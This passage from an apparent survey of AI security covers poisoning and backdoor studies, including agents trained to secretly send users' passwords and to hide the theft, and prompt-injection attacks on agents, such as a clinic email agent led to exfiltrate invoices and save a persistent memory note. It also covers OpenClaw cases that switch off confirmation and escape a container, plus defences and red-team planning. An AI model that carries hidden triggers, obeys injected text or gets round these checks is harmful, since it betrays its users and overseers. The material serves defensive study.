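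**Targeted poisoning** changes a model's output on a few chosen inputs. The gang in the hospital example might want the classifier to label one particular program as safe. Testing the classifier on thousands of other files would be unlikely to reveal the problem. Vassilev and colleagues call targeted poisoning attacks "notoriously challenging to defend against".

**Backdoor poisoning** trains a model to respond to a trigger. In the first such attack, in 2017, researchers put a small patch on some training images and changed their labels to one the researchers had chosen. The trained classifier then gave that label to any image with the patch. Later researchers used sunglasses and earrings as triggers for face recognition. An attacker with a backdoor can reuse the same trigger instead of working out a new change for every input, as in an evasion attack.

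Backdoors also do little harm to ordinary performance. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tested several simple classifiers on small pictures of clothes and handwritten digits. The backdoors worked on at least 96.7 per cent of pictures containing the trigger in every test. The largest loss of accuracy on normal pictures was 3.3 percentage points, when 20 per cent of the training data was poisoned. Label flipping, by contrast, visibly lowered accuracy.

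An attacker who can't control the labels can still do **clean-label poisoning**, in which every poisoned example has a correct label. It can be used for any of the three goals above. Suppose the gang uploads 500 harmless programs that all contain the same unusual text. The security company's analysts correctly label them harmless, and the classifier learns to treat the text as a sign of a harmless file. The gang later puts that text in its malware. Backdoors planted this way typically need more poisoned examples, but the attacker doesn't have to deceive the analysts.

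### Getting poisoned data into a web-scale dataset

By 2023 researchers had published hundreds of papers on poisoning, most of which assumed that an attacker could get examples into the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined whether an attacker could do this in practice and found two ways to do it.

The first concerns datasets of captioned images. Many publishers distribute only a list of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images. Some of the addresses are on expired domains, and anyone who buys one of these domains can serve a different image to everyone who later downloads the dataset. The researchers found that, for each of ten datasets, control of at least 0.01 per cent of the images would cost $60 a year or less.

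LAION-400M has about 400 million images, so 0.01 per cent is around 40,000. To test a smaller attack, the researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy and trained a model on it. The model misclassified the chosen image in 60 per cent of attempts. Attacks meant to make a safety filter classify an image as obscene worked more than 90 per cent of the time. These tests needed images with suitable captions, which the researchers chose from those that $1,000 would buy.

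The second way uses Wikipedia, which many developers train on. Editors undo most vandalism quickly, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, and a malicious edit made just before a snapshot stays in it permanently. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past edits, without making any of their own, that an attacker who timed his edits well could poison 6.5 per cent of English articles. They expected a real attacker to fall well below that figure because Wikipedia limits editing and bans abusive users.

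The researchers looked for signs that anyone had already bought domains to poison two of the image datasets. They found one suspicious domain, but its new owner was only using it to show advertisements. The study showed that poisoning was cheap but found no clear evidence that anyone had done it.

### The 250-document study

The datasets for large language models are so big that even 0.01 per cent of one is a lot of data. If an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the data, his task would grow with every new generation of models. In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published evidence that the task does not grow in this way.

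For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The larger models were trained on proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random into each training set and repeated every combination three times.

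Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input. The researchers counted an attack as successful if perplexity, a measure of how hard text is to predict, rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. An earlier study had used a fixed share of 0.1 per cent, which here would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length.

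One likely reason is that larger models learn from fewer examples. Another may be that the trigger rarely appears in clean text, so adding more clean text does little to undo what the model has learned about it. In the anomaly detector, every clean point pulls the centre back, so the attacker's share of the data matters.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger. The attack's success depended largely on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

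The result is narrower than some summaries suggest. A model that produces gibberish on cue is a nuisance, and the researchers chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it during training. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Their models were much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and they did not get a document into anyone else's dataset. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that the study makes poisoning more plausible but doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data.

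### What researchers found in 2026

Two later studies tested more harmful backdoors in AI agents, systems in which a model carries out actions through software tools.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned 0.1 per cent of the text used to train models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They then used clean post-training to make the models into agents that type commands on a computer. The backdoor, meant to make the agent run a command of the attacker's choice, survived post-training and was stronger in larger models. With a trigger that would occur naturally on the target's computers, the largest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7 per cent of requests, compared with 13.1 per cent for the smallest. With a rare string as the trigger, the largest model did so for only 10.5 per cent.

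These percentages favor the attacker, since an attack counts as successful if just one of 32 attempts works. The models were also small. Still, the study showed that clean post-training doesn't necessarily remove a backdoor, which was the most important question Souly and colleagues had left open.

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who fine-tunes a model and publishes it for others to download. The fine-tuned agents worked normally until the computer's date reached a chosen year. After that, they still did what the user asked, but on at least 99.6 per cent of requests they also sent the user's passwords to the attacker. In the main test, none of their replies mentioned the theft. The researchers had added the theft to training conversations whose replies did not mention it, but had not specifically trained the models to hide it.

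The three studies suggest very different requirements.

| Study | Backdoor | Poisoned examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish, planted in the original training | 100 | Failed |
| | | 250 | Worked at all four model sizes |
| Hu and colleagues | Attacker's command after a rare trigger, measured after clean post-training | About 2,500 | Worked on 1.4 per cent of requests |
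| | | About 500,000 | Worked on 20 per cent of requests in the same series of runs |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Password theft, planted by fine-tuning | Under 750 | Never took hold |
| | | About 1,000 or more | Often took hold |

The results aren't directly comparable, because the teams defined success differently and Hu and colleagues ran their low-dose tests only once. But ten times as many documents as in the 2025 study produced a much weaker effect when the behaviour was more complicated and the model went through post-training. The figure of 250 documents is therefore a poor estimate of how many a damaging attack would need.

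Pallakonda and colleagues agree with the earlier study that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, but they found that the share affects how well the backdoor stays hidden. When the poisoned examples did not outnumber the clean ones, 31 of 36 successful backdoors almost never activated without the trigger, compared with only 7 of 27 when they did.

### Other ways in

A poisoner doesn't have to wait for a developer to collect his web page. The last column gives the closest technique in ATLAS.

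| Way in | What the attacker changes | ATLAS technique |
|---|---|---|
| Published model | Parameters that others download and use | Publish Poisoned Models (AML.T0058) |
| Third-party dataset | Examples that a developer downloads or buys | Publish Poisoned Datasets (AML.T0019) |
| Federated training | Updates that participants send to a shared model | Poison AI Model (AML.T0018.000) |
| Retrieval database | Documents that a model looks up before answering | RAG Poisoning (AML.T0070) |

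A **published model** gives the attacker the most control because he trains it himself. The file may also contain ordinary malicious code that runs when someone opens it, which Kiribuchi and colleagues class separately as code injection. The distinction is useful because a virus scanner may recognise malicious code but not a backdoor, which is stored among the model's many numerical parameters.

An attacker who poisons a **third-party dataset** has to get past any checks the developer makes, but doesn't need access to the developer's computers. Developers also buy fine-tuning data from contractors. Souly and colleagues note that an attacker might infiltrate a contractor, though researchers have studied this less than poisoning through the web.

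In **federated training**, several organisations train copies of a model on their own data and send only the resulting changes to a central server, which averages them. Suppose ten hospitals take part, and an attacker who controls one of them wants to raise a certain parameter by 1. If the other nine send changes of 0 for that parameter, he can send a change of 10 to make the average 1. If the server caps each change at 1, the parameter rises by only 0.1, and if the server uses the median instead of the average, the parameter doesn't change.

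Real attackers can send updates that look more like honest ones, and Vassilev and colleagues say that attackers can get past the published defences this way. But an attacker who wants to ruin the shared model usually needs to control a large share of the participants, and most backdoors fade if the attacker's participants stop sending updates. Capping the size of updates also tends to make the model less accurate, perhaps because a hospital with unusual patients may have good reason to send a large update.

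Attackers may need to plant very few documents to poison a **retrieval database**. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an experiment in which five planted documents per question produced the attacker's chosen answer more than 90 per cent of the time. Five is far fewer than 250, but each set of five targeted only one question. Attackers can poison an agent's memory or tools in much the same way.

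### Ransomware samples sent to VirusTotal

Poisoning is difficult outside the laboratory because the attacker needs some control over training, but Vassilev and colleagues list three real cases. The one closest to the malware classifier comes from ATLAS and concerns VirusTotal, a service that collects suspicious files and shares information about them with security companies.

Someone submitted many similar but not identical files from one family of ransomware, which is malware used to lock a victim's data and demand payment. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the purpose was to make classifiers trained on these files misjudge that family.

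This is fairly good evidence that somebody submitted a strange batch of files, but much weaker evidence of a successful attack. A criminal might also submit many variants to check which antivirus products detect them. The account in the NIST taxonomy doesn't identify a culprit or include measurements of how classifiers changed afterwards.

The effect is clearer with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew within 24 hours because of what it had learned from users. In the third case, attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. Like the anomaly detector, all three systems kept learning from new data that outsiders could supply. None of the cases involved a hidden trigger in a large language model.

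### Defences and their measured limits

**Provenance** means knowing where data came from and whether anyone has changed it since. A dataset's publisher can list each image's hash, a short code that changes if the file changes at all, and users can discard images that don't match. Six datasets added hashes after Carlini and colleagues warned their publishers. Checking hashes lets users reject images an attacker has swapped, but they also lose images that someone has merely resized. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023 and only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so a user who checked would have discarded 62 per cent of the available images. Hashes don't help if an image was already poisoned when the publisher collected it.

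The researchers suggested delaying the release of each Wikipedia snapshot so that editors have time to correct it. They estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50 to 90 per cent. An edit that looks correct to human editors would still stay in the snapshot.

**Filtering** means removing suspicious examples before training. One early method leaves out any example that makes the model less accurate when added. This works against crude label flipping but would miss a backdoor example, which barely affects accuracy. Other methods flag clusters of unusual examples. They work better when the attacker controls a fairly large part of the data, and researchers found two of them ineffective against clean-label backdoors in malware classifiers.

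In the 250-document study, an attack with 100 poisoned documents failed. Judging by that result, a filter would have to catch 60 per cent of the poisoned documents if the attacker planted 250, and 96 per cent if the attacker planted 2,500. It would also have to remove very few clean documents. The largest model's training set would contain about 155 million documents if they were all as long as the poisoned ones, so a filter that wrongly removed one clean document in a thousand would discard about 155,000. In the study by Hu and colleagues, the most effective poisoned documents were ordinary prose, which is hard for a filter to distinguish from clean text.

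**Trigger detection** starts from the finished model. For each label an image classifier can assign, the defender searches for the smallest patch that makes the model give every picture that label. If one label needs a much smaller patch than the others, it may be the target of a backdoor. The method assumes that the trigger is a fixed pattern, so it has trouble with triggers that vary from one input to the next. Vassilev and colleagues also cite a proof that nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature of the data without some assumption about the attack.

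*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that researchers have mostly tested defences with at most 5 per cent of the training data poisoned. That limit is reasonable for an outside attacker, but someone who publishes a model can poison as much of its training data as they like.

**Voting** can guarantee mathematically that a limited number of poisoned examples won't change a verdict. The developer splits the data into separate parts, trains a model on each and takes the majority verdict. Each poisoned example can affect only one model. If eight of eleven models call a file malicious, an attacker must change three votes to reverse the verdict, so two poisoned examples are not enough. Guaranteeing a verdict against 250 examples would require a lead of more than 500 votes, because each changed vote cuts the lead by two. That might be possible with small classifiers, but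 training more than 500 large language models for one product is impractical.

**Retraining** from scratch on clean data removes the effect of poisoning if the developer can find the poisoned examples. Training the existing model further takes less compute but is unreliable. Souly and colleagues found that more clean training slowly weakened one of their backdoors, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it. In the largest model that Hu and colleagues studied, the naturally occurring trigger worked on 92.0 per cent of requests after the first stage of post-training and 92.7 per cent after the last.

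**Watching what an agent does** doesn't require finding the poison. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that checks each action before the agent carries it out. A small classifier examines every action, and a language model then reads the conversation to decide whether the most suspicious ones fit the user's request. In their tests, the monitor caught every password theft and wrongly flagged 1.73 per cent of legitimate actions, which would mean about 17 false alarms a day for an agent that takes 1,000 legitimate actions daily. However, all the thefts used the same command, so the result doesn't show whether the monitor would catch thefts that use other commands.

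Running a model with more randomness than usual sometimes makes a backdoor appear without its trigger. At one setting, the researchers' smaller model attempted the theft on 1.28 per cent of ordinary requests, so a tester who tried 300 could expect to see it about four times. The test requires only the model file and a way to recognise a harmful action. Standard safety benchmarks, which many people rely on when choosing a model to download, did not distinguish the poisoned models from the clean ones.

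## Prompt injection and attacks on AI agents

In prompt injection, the attacker only has to get text into the model's input, which requires no access to training and no mathematics. The attack leaves the model's parameters θ unchanged, whereas poisoning stores the attacker's influence in them.

### Why a language model mixes up instructions and data

A language model takes in one sequence of tokens, *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, and computes the probability of each possible next token:

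*p*(*t*ₙ₊₁ | *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ).

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any document the software has fetched as a single sequence of tokens, with no separate record of who wrote each token. Developers put markers between the parts and train the model to give some parts priority. But the markers are tokens too, so an attacker can try to imitate them, and training makes the model likely, but not certain, to respect them.

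Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Simon Willison coined the term in September 2022, according to *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026). Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the form entry to the database separately. A language model has no separate channels for instructions and data, and adding them wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the same text can be either, depending on what the user wants. For example, an email asking to move a meeting to Thursday is data if the user wants a summary of her mail, but an instruction if she wants her calendar kept up to date.

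Brodt and colleagues think the comparison with SQL injection also makes prompt injection sound too mild. SQL injection usually harms one database, while an injected prompt can reach whatever the application has permission to use. Prompt injection is also less predictable, since the same text may work once and fail the next time.

### Direct and indirect injection

In direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the instructions into the application. In indirect injection, which researchers described in 2023, the attacker puts the instructions in a web page, document or message that the model reads while handling someone else's request. Images and sound recordings can also carry instructions.

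Direct injection mostly affects the attacker's own session, but MITRE gives the example of an agent in a shared Slack channel, where one person's message can change how the agent treats everyone else. Indirect injection spreads more easily, because a single web page can affect every user whose agent reads it.

Prompt injection can work without getting the model past its restrictions, so it differs from jailbreaking, although many people use the terms interchangeably. An attacker who wants an email agent to forward a message may not need a jailbreak, because forwarding messages is part of the agent's job.

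### An attack on an email agent

Suppose the office manager of a clinic uses an agent that can read her mailbox and the clinic's shared files, send messages, and save notes to a memory it consults in later sessions. A stranger sends her a message that looks like a supplier's query but contains text meant for the agent. Nothing happens until she asks the agent to summarise the morning's mail.

| What happens | ATLAS technique |
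|---|---|
| The agent opens the message, and the stranger's text enters the model's input | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (AML.T0051.001) |
| The agent searches the shared files for patients' invoices, which the manager did not ask for | AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053), Data from AI Services: AI Agent Tools (AML.T0085.001) |
| It emails the invoices to the stranger | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086) |
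| It saves a note to do the same with future invoices | AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory (AML.T0080.000) |

The stranger carried out the attack through the manager's own agent, without stealing a password or installing malware. The agent had permission for every step, so the clinic's logs show it reading files and sending mail, as it does every day.

Willison says that an agent can leak data in this way if it is exposed to untrusted text, has access to sensitive data and can communicate with the outside. Removing any one of these stops the leak, but an email agent needs all three to do much of its job. Blocking the send tool may not be enough. In a technique MITRE calls LLM Response Rendering, the model's reply contains an image address, and the user's own software sends out private data when it loads the image.

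The saved note matters most in the long run because it remains even if the manager deletes the stranger's message. Brodt and colleagues distinguish text in the agent's memory, which enters every session, from text in a mailbox or document, which works only when the agent happens to retrieve it. If the manager makes 40 requests a day and the agent retrieves the stranger's message for one in 20, the message affects two requests a day, while the note affects all 40.

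### How agents changed ATLAS

Before September 2025, ATLAS had no entries for the last two steps of this attack. MITRE has since added techniques for attacking most parts of an agent.

| Added | What the attacker goes after | Techniques |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Memory and conversations | AI Agent Context Poisoning |
| | Settings | Discover AI Agent Configuration, Modify AI Agent Configuration |
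| | Passwords and keys | Credentials from AI Agent Configuration, RAG Credential Harvesting |
| | Data the agent can reach | Data from AI Services, Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation |
| Early 2026 | Tools and what they return | AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting, AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning, AI Agent Clickbait, Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation |
| March 2026 | The supply of tools | AI Agent Tool Poisoning, AI Supply Chain Rug Pull, AI Supply Chain Reputation Inflation |

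Several entries cover credentials because an agent needs keys to use other services, and people often leave those keys in a settings file. AI Agent Clickbait means designing a web page so that an agent browsing it clicks or copies something harmful. In a rug pull, the attacker publishes a harmless tool, waits for people to adopt it and then releases a malicious update.

Zenity adapted most of the September entries from its existing catalogue and also contributed to the early 2026 additions. It sells security for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in how much of ATLAS covers them, although that doesn't make the techniques any less real.

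In July 2026 MITRE divided AI Agent Tool Poisoning into three sub-techniques and gave each a different maturity rating. It rates poisoning a tool's description, which the model reads when choosing what to use, as demonstrated, and poisoning the tool's answers as only feasible. Poisoning the tool's code is the closest of the three to ordinary malware and has the best evidence of criminal use. MITRE rates it as realized and cites a report of a published email tool that stole its users' messages. In that kind of attack, the model doesn't have to follow any malicious instruction, because it calls the tool as usual and the code sends the attacker a copy.

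The numbering of these entries has already changed. *Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool*, a page in MITRE's D3FEND catalogue of defences, lists this method as AML.T0104, while the July file describes the same method under AML.T0115.002.

MITRE added Lateral Movement as a tactic on 27 October 2025. The record gives no reason, but MITRE notes in the description that agents commonly have more permissions than ordinary user accounts, which makes them attractive targets. On the same day, MITRE created two techniques, Process Discovery and OS Credential Dumping, which cover an intruder already on a computer who looks for AI software or for passwords to other AI services. The tactic therefore seems to have come more from conventional break-ins that reach AI systems than from injected text that spreads between agents.

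### The OpenClaw investigation

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that connects to messaging services such as WhatsApp and Slack and carries out tasks on a user's computer. Users can extend it with "skills", small packages that other people write and share. MITRE (2026) published an investigation of OpenClaw on 9 February, covering four cases from the previous two weeks.

| Case and date | How it began | What followed |
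|---|---|---|
| Exposed controls, 25 January (AML.CS0048) | A researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages open to the internet | He could read keys to connected services in the settings file. By typing requests into the chat he ran skills and got full control of the container, the closed-off space in which the agent worked |
| Poisoned skill, 26 January (AML.CS0049) | Researchers published a skill with a malicious prompt hidden inside it | The skill could run any code on the user's computer |
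| One-click takeover, 1 February (AML.CS0050) | A user clicks a link to a malicious web page | The page changes OpenClaw's settings, switches off the request for the user's confirmation, gets out of the container and runs commands on the computer itself |
| Remote control, 3 February (AML.CS0051) | OpenClaw reads a web page prepared by the security company HiddenLayer | Text on the page imitates OpenClaw's control markers and gets the model to run a script. The script adds lasting instructions to later prompts, and the attacker can then send new commands from a server |

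Researchers found or demonstrated all four cases, and MITRE doesn't report a criminal attack in any of them. In the second case, the researchers also exploited flaws in the skill registry to make the package look trustworthy, and it passed 4,000 downloads within an hour. MITRE doesn't say how many of those downloads came from people who installed the skill.

According to MITRE, the techniques that recurred were direct and indirect prompt injection, use of the agent's tools, and changes to the agent's configuration. None of these appears in all four of MITRE's case summaries. In the exposed-controls case, the researcher typed directly into the chat, and the summary of the one-click case doesn't mention misleading the model. A perfect defence against indirect injection would have stopped two of the four attacks. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest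 Techniques*, calls the recurring steps "chokepoint techniques that adversaries rely on", but four exercises by researchers are limited evidence for such a broad claim.

It is hard to tell which techniques were new. MITRE says it discovered seven techniques "unique to OpenClaw" but doesn't mark them in its table, and many of the entries there are older. Those for memory, configuration and exfiltration through tools, for instance, date from September 2025. One of the seven may be publishing poisoned agent tools, because its description gives OpenClaw's skill registry as an example, although the technique is missing from the table. MITRE also says that all the techniques had been demonstrated or realized elsewhere, which would mean that none of them is unique to OpenClaw.

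The table is more useful on defences. It gives mitigations for most techniques, but lists those for three (malicious links, escaping from the container and changing the agent's configuration) as "Still Under Investigation". Changing the configuration was one of the recurring steps, so in February MITRE had no mitigation to recommend for a step it considered central. OpenClaw's community has since described the project's risks in ATLAS terms in *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*.

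### The promptware kill chain

A kill chain is a model of an attack as a series of stages, each of which gives the defender a chance to stop it. Brodt and colleagues propose one for promptware, their term for prompts that work like malware. They applied it to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. The last column shows how many cases are marked as including each stage in their table of incidents.

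| Stage | What happens | Cases out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial Access | The attacker's text enters the model's input | 36 |
| Privilege Escalation | The model ignores its restrictions | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The injected text gets the model to find out what files and tools it can reach | 1 |
| Persistence | The text survives into later sessions | 17 |
| Command and Control | The attacker sends fresh instructions | 2 |
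| Lateral Movement | The attack spreads to other agents, programs or people | 11 |
| Actions on Objective | Data leaks, code runs or money moves | 36 |

In a prompt injection attack, reconnaissance comes after access, rather than before it as in an ordinary break-in, because the injected text may reach an application the attacker has never seen. Most attackers write for one particular product and can skip this stage. Command and control requires persistence, because the agent must retain the instruction to check for new commands.

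The Morris II worm of March 2024 made email assistants copy its text into outgoing messages, which then infected the recipients' assistants. In October 2024, the researcher Johann Rehberger stored instructions in ChatGPT's memory that made it keep fetching new commands from a web page. In 2025, researchers used calendar invitations to get Google Assistant to operate smart-home devices and start covert video surveillance.

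No case went through more than five of the seven stages, so the full chain describes a possible attack rather than an observed one. The number of cases that reached at least four stages is 21 in the paper's abstract, 15 in its introduction and 22 in its table of incidents. Nearly every case includes access, escalation and a final action, so it needs only one more stage to reach four. Brodt and colleagues also apply the escalation label loosely in some cases. For example, they count an assistant's automatic mixing of retrieved documents, which is hard to describe as jailbreaking.

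They argue that attacks have steadily grown longer. By their count, the average case had 2.7 stages in 2023, 3.8 in 2024 and 4.0 in 2025–26. Most of the rise came between 2023 and 2024, and the 2023 average is based on only three cases. The rise may also reflect changes in the products as much as in the attackers, since an attacker can't persist in an assistant's memory if it doesn't have one.

Most of the 36 cases are demonstrations by researchers, though usually against real products. In one case that involved real money, an AI agent called Freysa lost $47,000 in November 2024. The news article Brodt and colleagues cite describes a hacker who "wins" the money on the 482nd attempt, which sounds more like a contest than a robbery. They also give a theft from a cryptocurrency bot called AIXBT as an example of promptware, but according to the headline of the article they cite, the thief was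 a hacker who got into the bot's dashboard. The survey is good evidence that these attacks work on products people use, but only weak evidence that criminals often carry them out.

It can't show how often attacks succeed either, because it collects attacks that worked. Even a low success rate can be enough for an attacker who can easily make many attempts. If an agent ignores 99 per cent of injected messages, and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 100 messages has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Companies can measure the rate for their own systems. Cunningham and Dotter describe test code from MITRE's Secure AI project that carries out prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot and lets the tester swap in different models.

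### Defences and what they cost in usefulness

A filter that looks for suspicious text is the easiest defence to add, but it misses some attacks and needs constant updating. Structural defences limit what injected text can do if it gets through. Brodt and colleagues rated how much each defence interferes with normal use, but they relied on their own judgement and ran no experiments.

| Defence | How the clinic might apply it | What the manager loses | Interference |
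|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models for instructions and data | A second model with no tools reads the mail and passes on only set details, such as dates and amounts | Help with anything the set details don't cover | High |
| Plan first, read later | The agent fixes its list of actions before it opens any mail | The ability to change course because of what a message says | Medium |
| Least privilege | The agent can't send mail while it is writing a summary | Flexibility, when a task turns out to need another tool | Medium |
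| Sandboxing | The agent works on copies of a few files, in a closed-off space | Access to everything else | High |
| User confirmation | The manager approves each outgoing message | Time and attention | Medium |
| Resetting memory | The clinic wipes the agent's notes regularly | Preferences she wanted it to remember | High |

Separating the models is the strongest of these defenses against the email attack, because the only model with tools never reads the stranger's text. But it also removes much of the reason to have an agent, since the manager wanted one that could open a message, work out what the sender needed and deal with it. Planning first keeps more of that ability and stops the stranger's text from adding a new action, but the text can still affect the contents of a planned message. Attackers have also got around planning first by leaving an instruction that takes effect during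 a later request.

Brodt and colleagues conclude that every method that prevents an attack outright significantly reduces usefulness, while methods that reduce it less only make an attack less likely to succeed. They find that developers have concentrated on the first two stages of an attack. They list three defences against lateral movement and none against reconnaissance.

Least privilege probably gives most organisations the most protection for the effort. An agent doesn't need to send mail to write a summary, so removing its send tool during summaries sacrifices almost no functionality. Least privilege is harder to apply to tasks such as answering suppliers, which require private files, strangers' messages and outgoing mail at the same time.

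Approval makes sense for those tasks, but it wears people out. Suppose the agent sends 120 messages a day and the manager needs 15 seconds to check each one. She would spend half an hour a day on it, and by the second week she would probably be approving messages without reading them. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) call this approval fatigue in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, and warn that an attacker could wait for a busy period before attempting anything dangerous. They also warn that the request can mislead, as when "Update customer record" stands for a direct change to a live database. Their threats came from a language model's analysis that a specialist then reviewed, so the danger is plausible but not measured.

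The clinic could ask for approval only when a message goes to a new address or has a patient's file attached. If six messages a day needed approval, checking them would take a minute and a half. The rule would have caught the stranger's request for invoices on both counts. It would miss a message to a known supplier whose account an attacker had taken over, unless a patient's file was attached.

The agent also has to be unable to change the approval requirement. In the one-click attack on OpenClaw, the malicious page used the agent's own controls to turn off the confirmation setting.

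An agent's memory needs similar care. MITRE found that OpenClaw stored web pages, the user's commands and the output of skills in the same way, without recording how far to trust each one or when it should expire. If the clinic's agent labelled its notes by source, it could refuse to treat a stranger's email as a standing instruction. But it would then have to ask the manager before remembering a supplier's new delivery day, which is routine work she got the agent to handle.

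## How techniques are joined into a campaign plan

The stranger who attacked the clinic's email agent needed the injected text to reach the agent's tools, and the tools to get the invoices out. A campaign plan sets out such dependencies in advance. Authorized red teams write plans for their own exercises, and threat analysts reconstruct attackers' plans from the traces an attack leaves.

### The planning cycle

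Suppose the hospital hires a red team to test whether its malware classifier would stop a determined gang. This time the team can't get a trial copy of the product.

| Stage | What the red team does |
|---|---|
| Fix the objective and limits | Agrees to run a harmless test program on a workstation and read a dummy billing record, without opening real patients' files |
| Map the system | Draws the classifier, the workstations, the mail server and the people who can change the settings |
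| List the available access | Notes that it can send email to staff but can't query the classifier |
| Choose techniques | Rules out a proxy model for now, because training one needs verdicts, and settles on a test phishing email |
| Prepare offline | Writes the email and the test program |
| Act | Sends the email and gets a staff member's login |
| Measure | Counts attempts and successes, and asks which ones the hospital noticed |
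| Revise | Adds the workstation to its access, which makes a proxy model possible, and chooses again |

Microsoft's AI red team, which had tested more than 100 products by October 2024, starts with an outcome that could hurt someone and works backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich et al., 2025) recommends this approach. A team that starts from a favourite technique will probably find something, but what it finds may not matter. The same language model is much more dangerous when summarising patients' records than when helping people write stories.

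For each attack, the team records the system, the actor, the TTPs, the weakness and the impact. The actor doesn't have to be hostile. In one exercise, the testers played a distressed person talking to a chatbot.

Limits are harder to set for attacks on training. *AI Integrity* (2026), which proposes government-led exercises against leading AI companies, would confine these attacks to isolated computers, replica training pipelines and representative versions of the model. This protects the real product, but a replica may not include the forgotten server or carelessly granted permission that a real attacker would use. The proposal leaves open how to run an exercise on poisoning pre-training data.

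Writing down the objective and limits also helps outsiders judge the result. If the hospital's red team fails to get past the classifier in two days, for example, that is only weak evidence that a gang with two months would fail too. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, found no settled meaning of "red-teaming" in the AI industry and argued that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". They offer a list of questions to use when planning an exercise.

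### What each technique needs and yields

Attackers choose techniques according to what each one requires. *Zen and the Art of Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Pearce and Severi, lists the requirements and outcomes of five kinds of attack. Prompt injection can be described in the same way, and the last column adds what an attacker might do next.

| Technique | Needs | Yields | What that makes possible |
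|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction of a model | Some starting data, and a way to submit inputs and see the answers | A local copy | Testing other attacks offline |
| Evasion | A starting input that the attacker can change | An input the model misjudges | Getting past a filter or login |
| Inversion | A label of interest, and confidence scores | A rough reconstruction of what the model learned for that label | Finding out about private training data |
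| Membership inference | A record to test, and the model's answers | Evidence of whether the record was in the training data | Learning a private fact about someone |
| Poisoning | A way to alter the training data or process | A corrupted model | Using a backdoor later |
| Prompt injection | A way to get text into the model's input | An action taken with the agent's permissions | Reading files, sending messages or changing settings |

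Pearce and Severi call copying a model the most fundamental attack and recommend it "all the time", because the copy is the basis for offline work. They would use poisoning only if they had access to the training process and understood the model. They also advise red teams to keep their data, trained models and successful inputs, since these can reduce the work needed for the next exercise.

*Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) expresses such requirements as formal rules. Evasion using only a model's decisions has five preconditions: an attacker, a model, a weakness to evasion, the ability to query the model, and knowledge of its task. Poisoning a model with examples prepared on a proxy model has ten, including permission to change both the training data and the labels, and an operator who keeps retraining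 the model. A program can link two rules when the consequence of one is a precondition of the other. For example, breaking into a server may let an attacker read the model file, which provides the knowledge needed for a white-box attack.

Some techniques also require the target to have certain abilities. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a small model may not be able to decode instructions written in an unusual encoding, so testing it with them would waste time. A larger model may decode them well enough to follow them.

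In one of Microsoft's operations, the team used prompt injections in a less common language to discover the names of a system's internal functions. It needed those names for the next step, which used indirect injection to get the model to write a script that called the functions. The team then ran the script to extract private data.

The output of one step also has to remain effective until the next step uses it. In Pearce and Severi's example, an altered image is saved as a JPG. The compression discards small details and may remove the alteration that fooled the classifier.

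### Why ordinary intrusion is often cheaper

An attacker who steals the model file needs neither queries nor a proxy model, so one stolen password may save a lot of work.

According to *AI Integrity*, a successful attack on a model's integrity typically has two phases. The attacker first gets into the infrastructure through a network break-in, stolen credentials or an insider, then interferes with the model's development. Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, analysed 26 attacks from ATLAS, including a Microsoft exercise against one of its Azure cloud services. The red team first took the model and its data, then used them to craft adversarial inputs.

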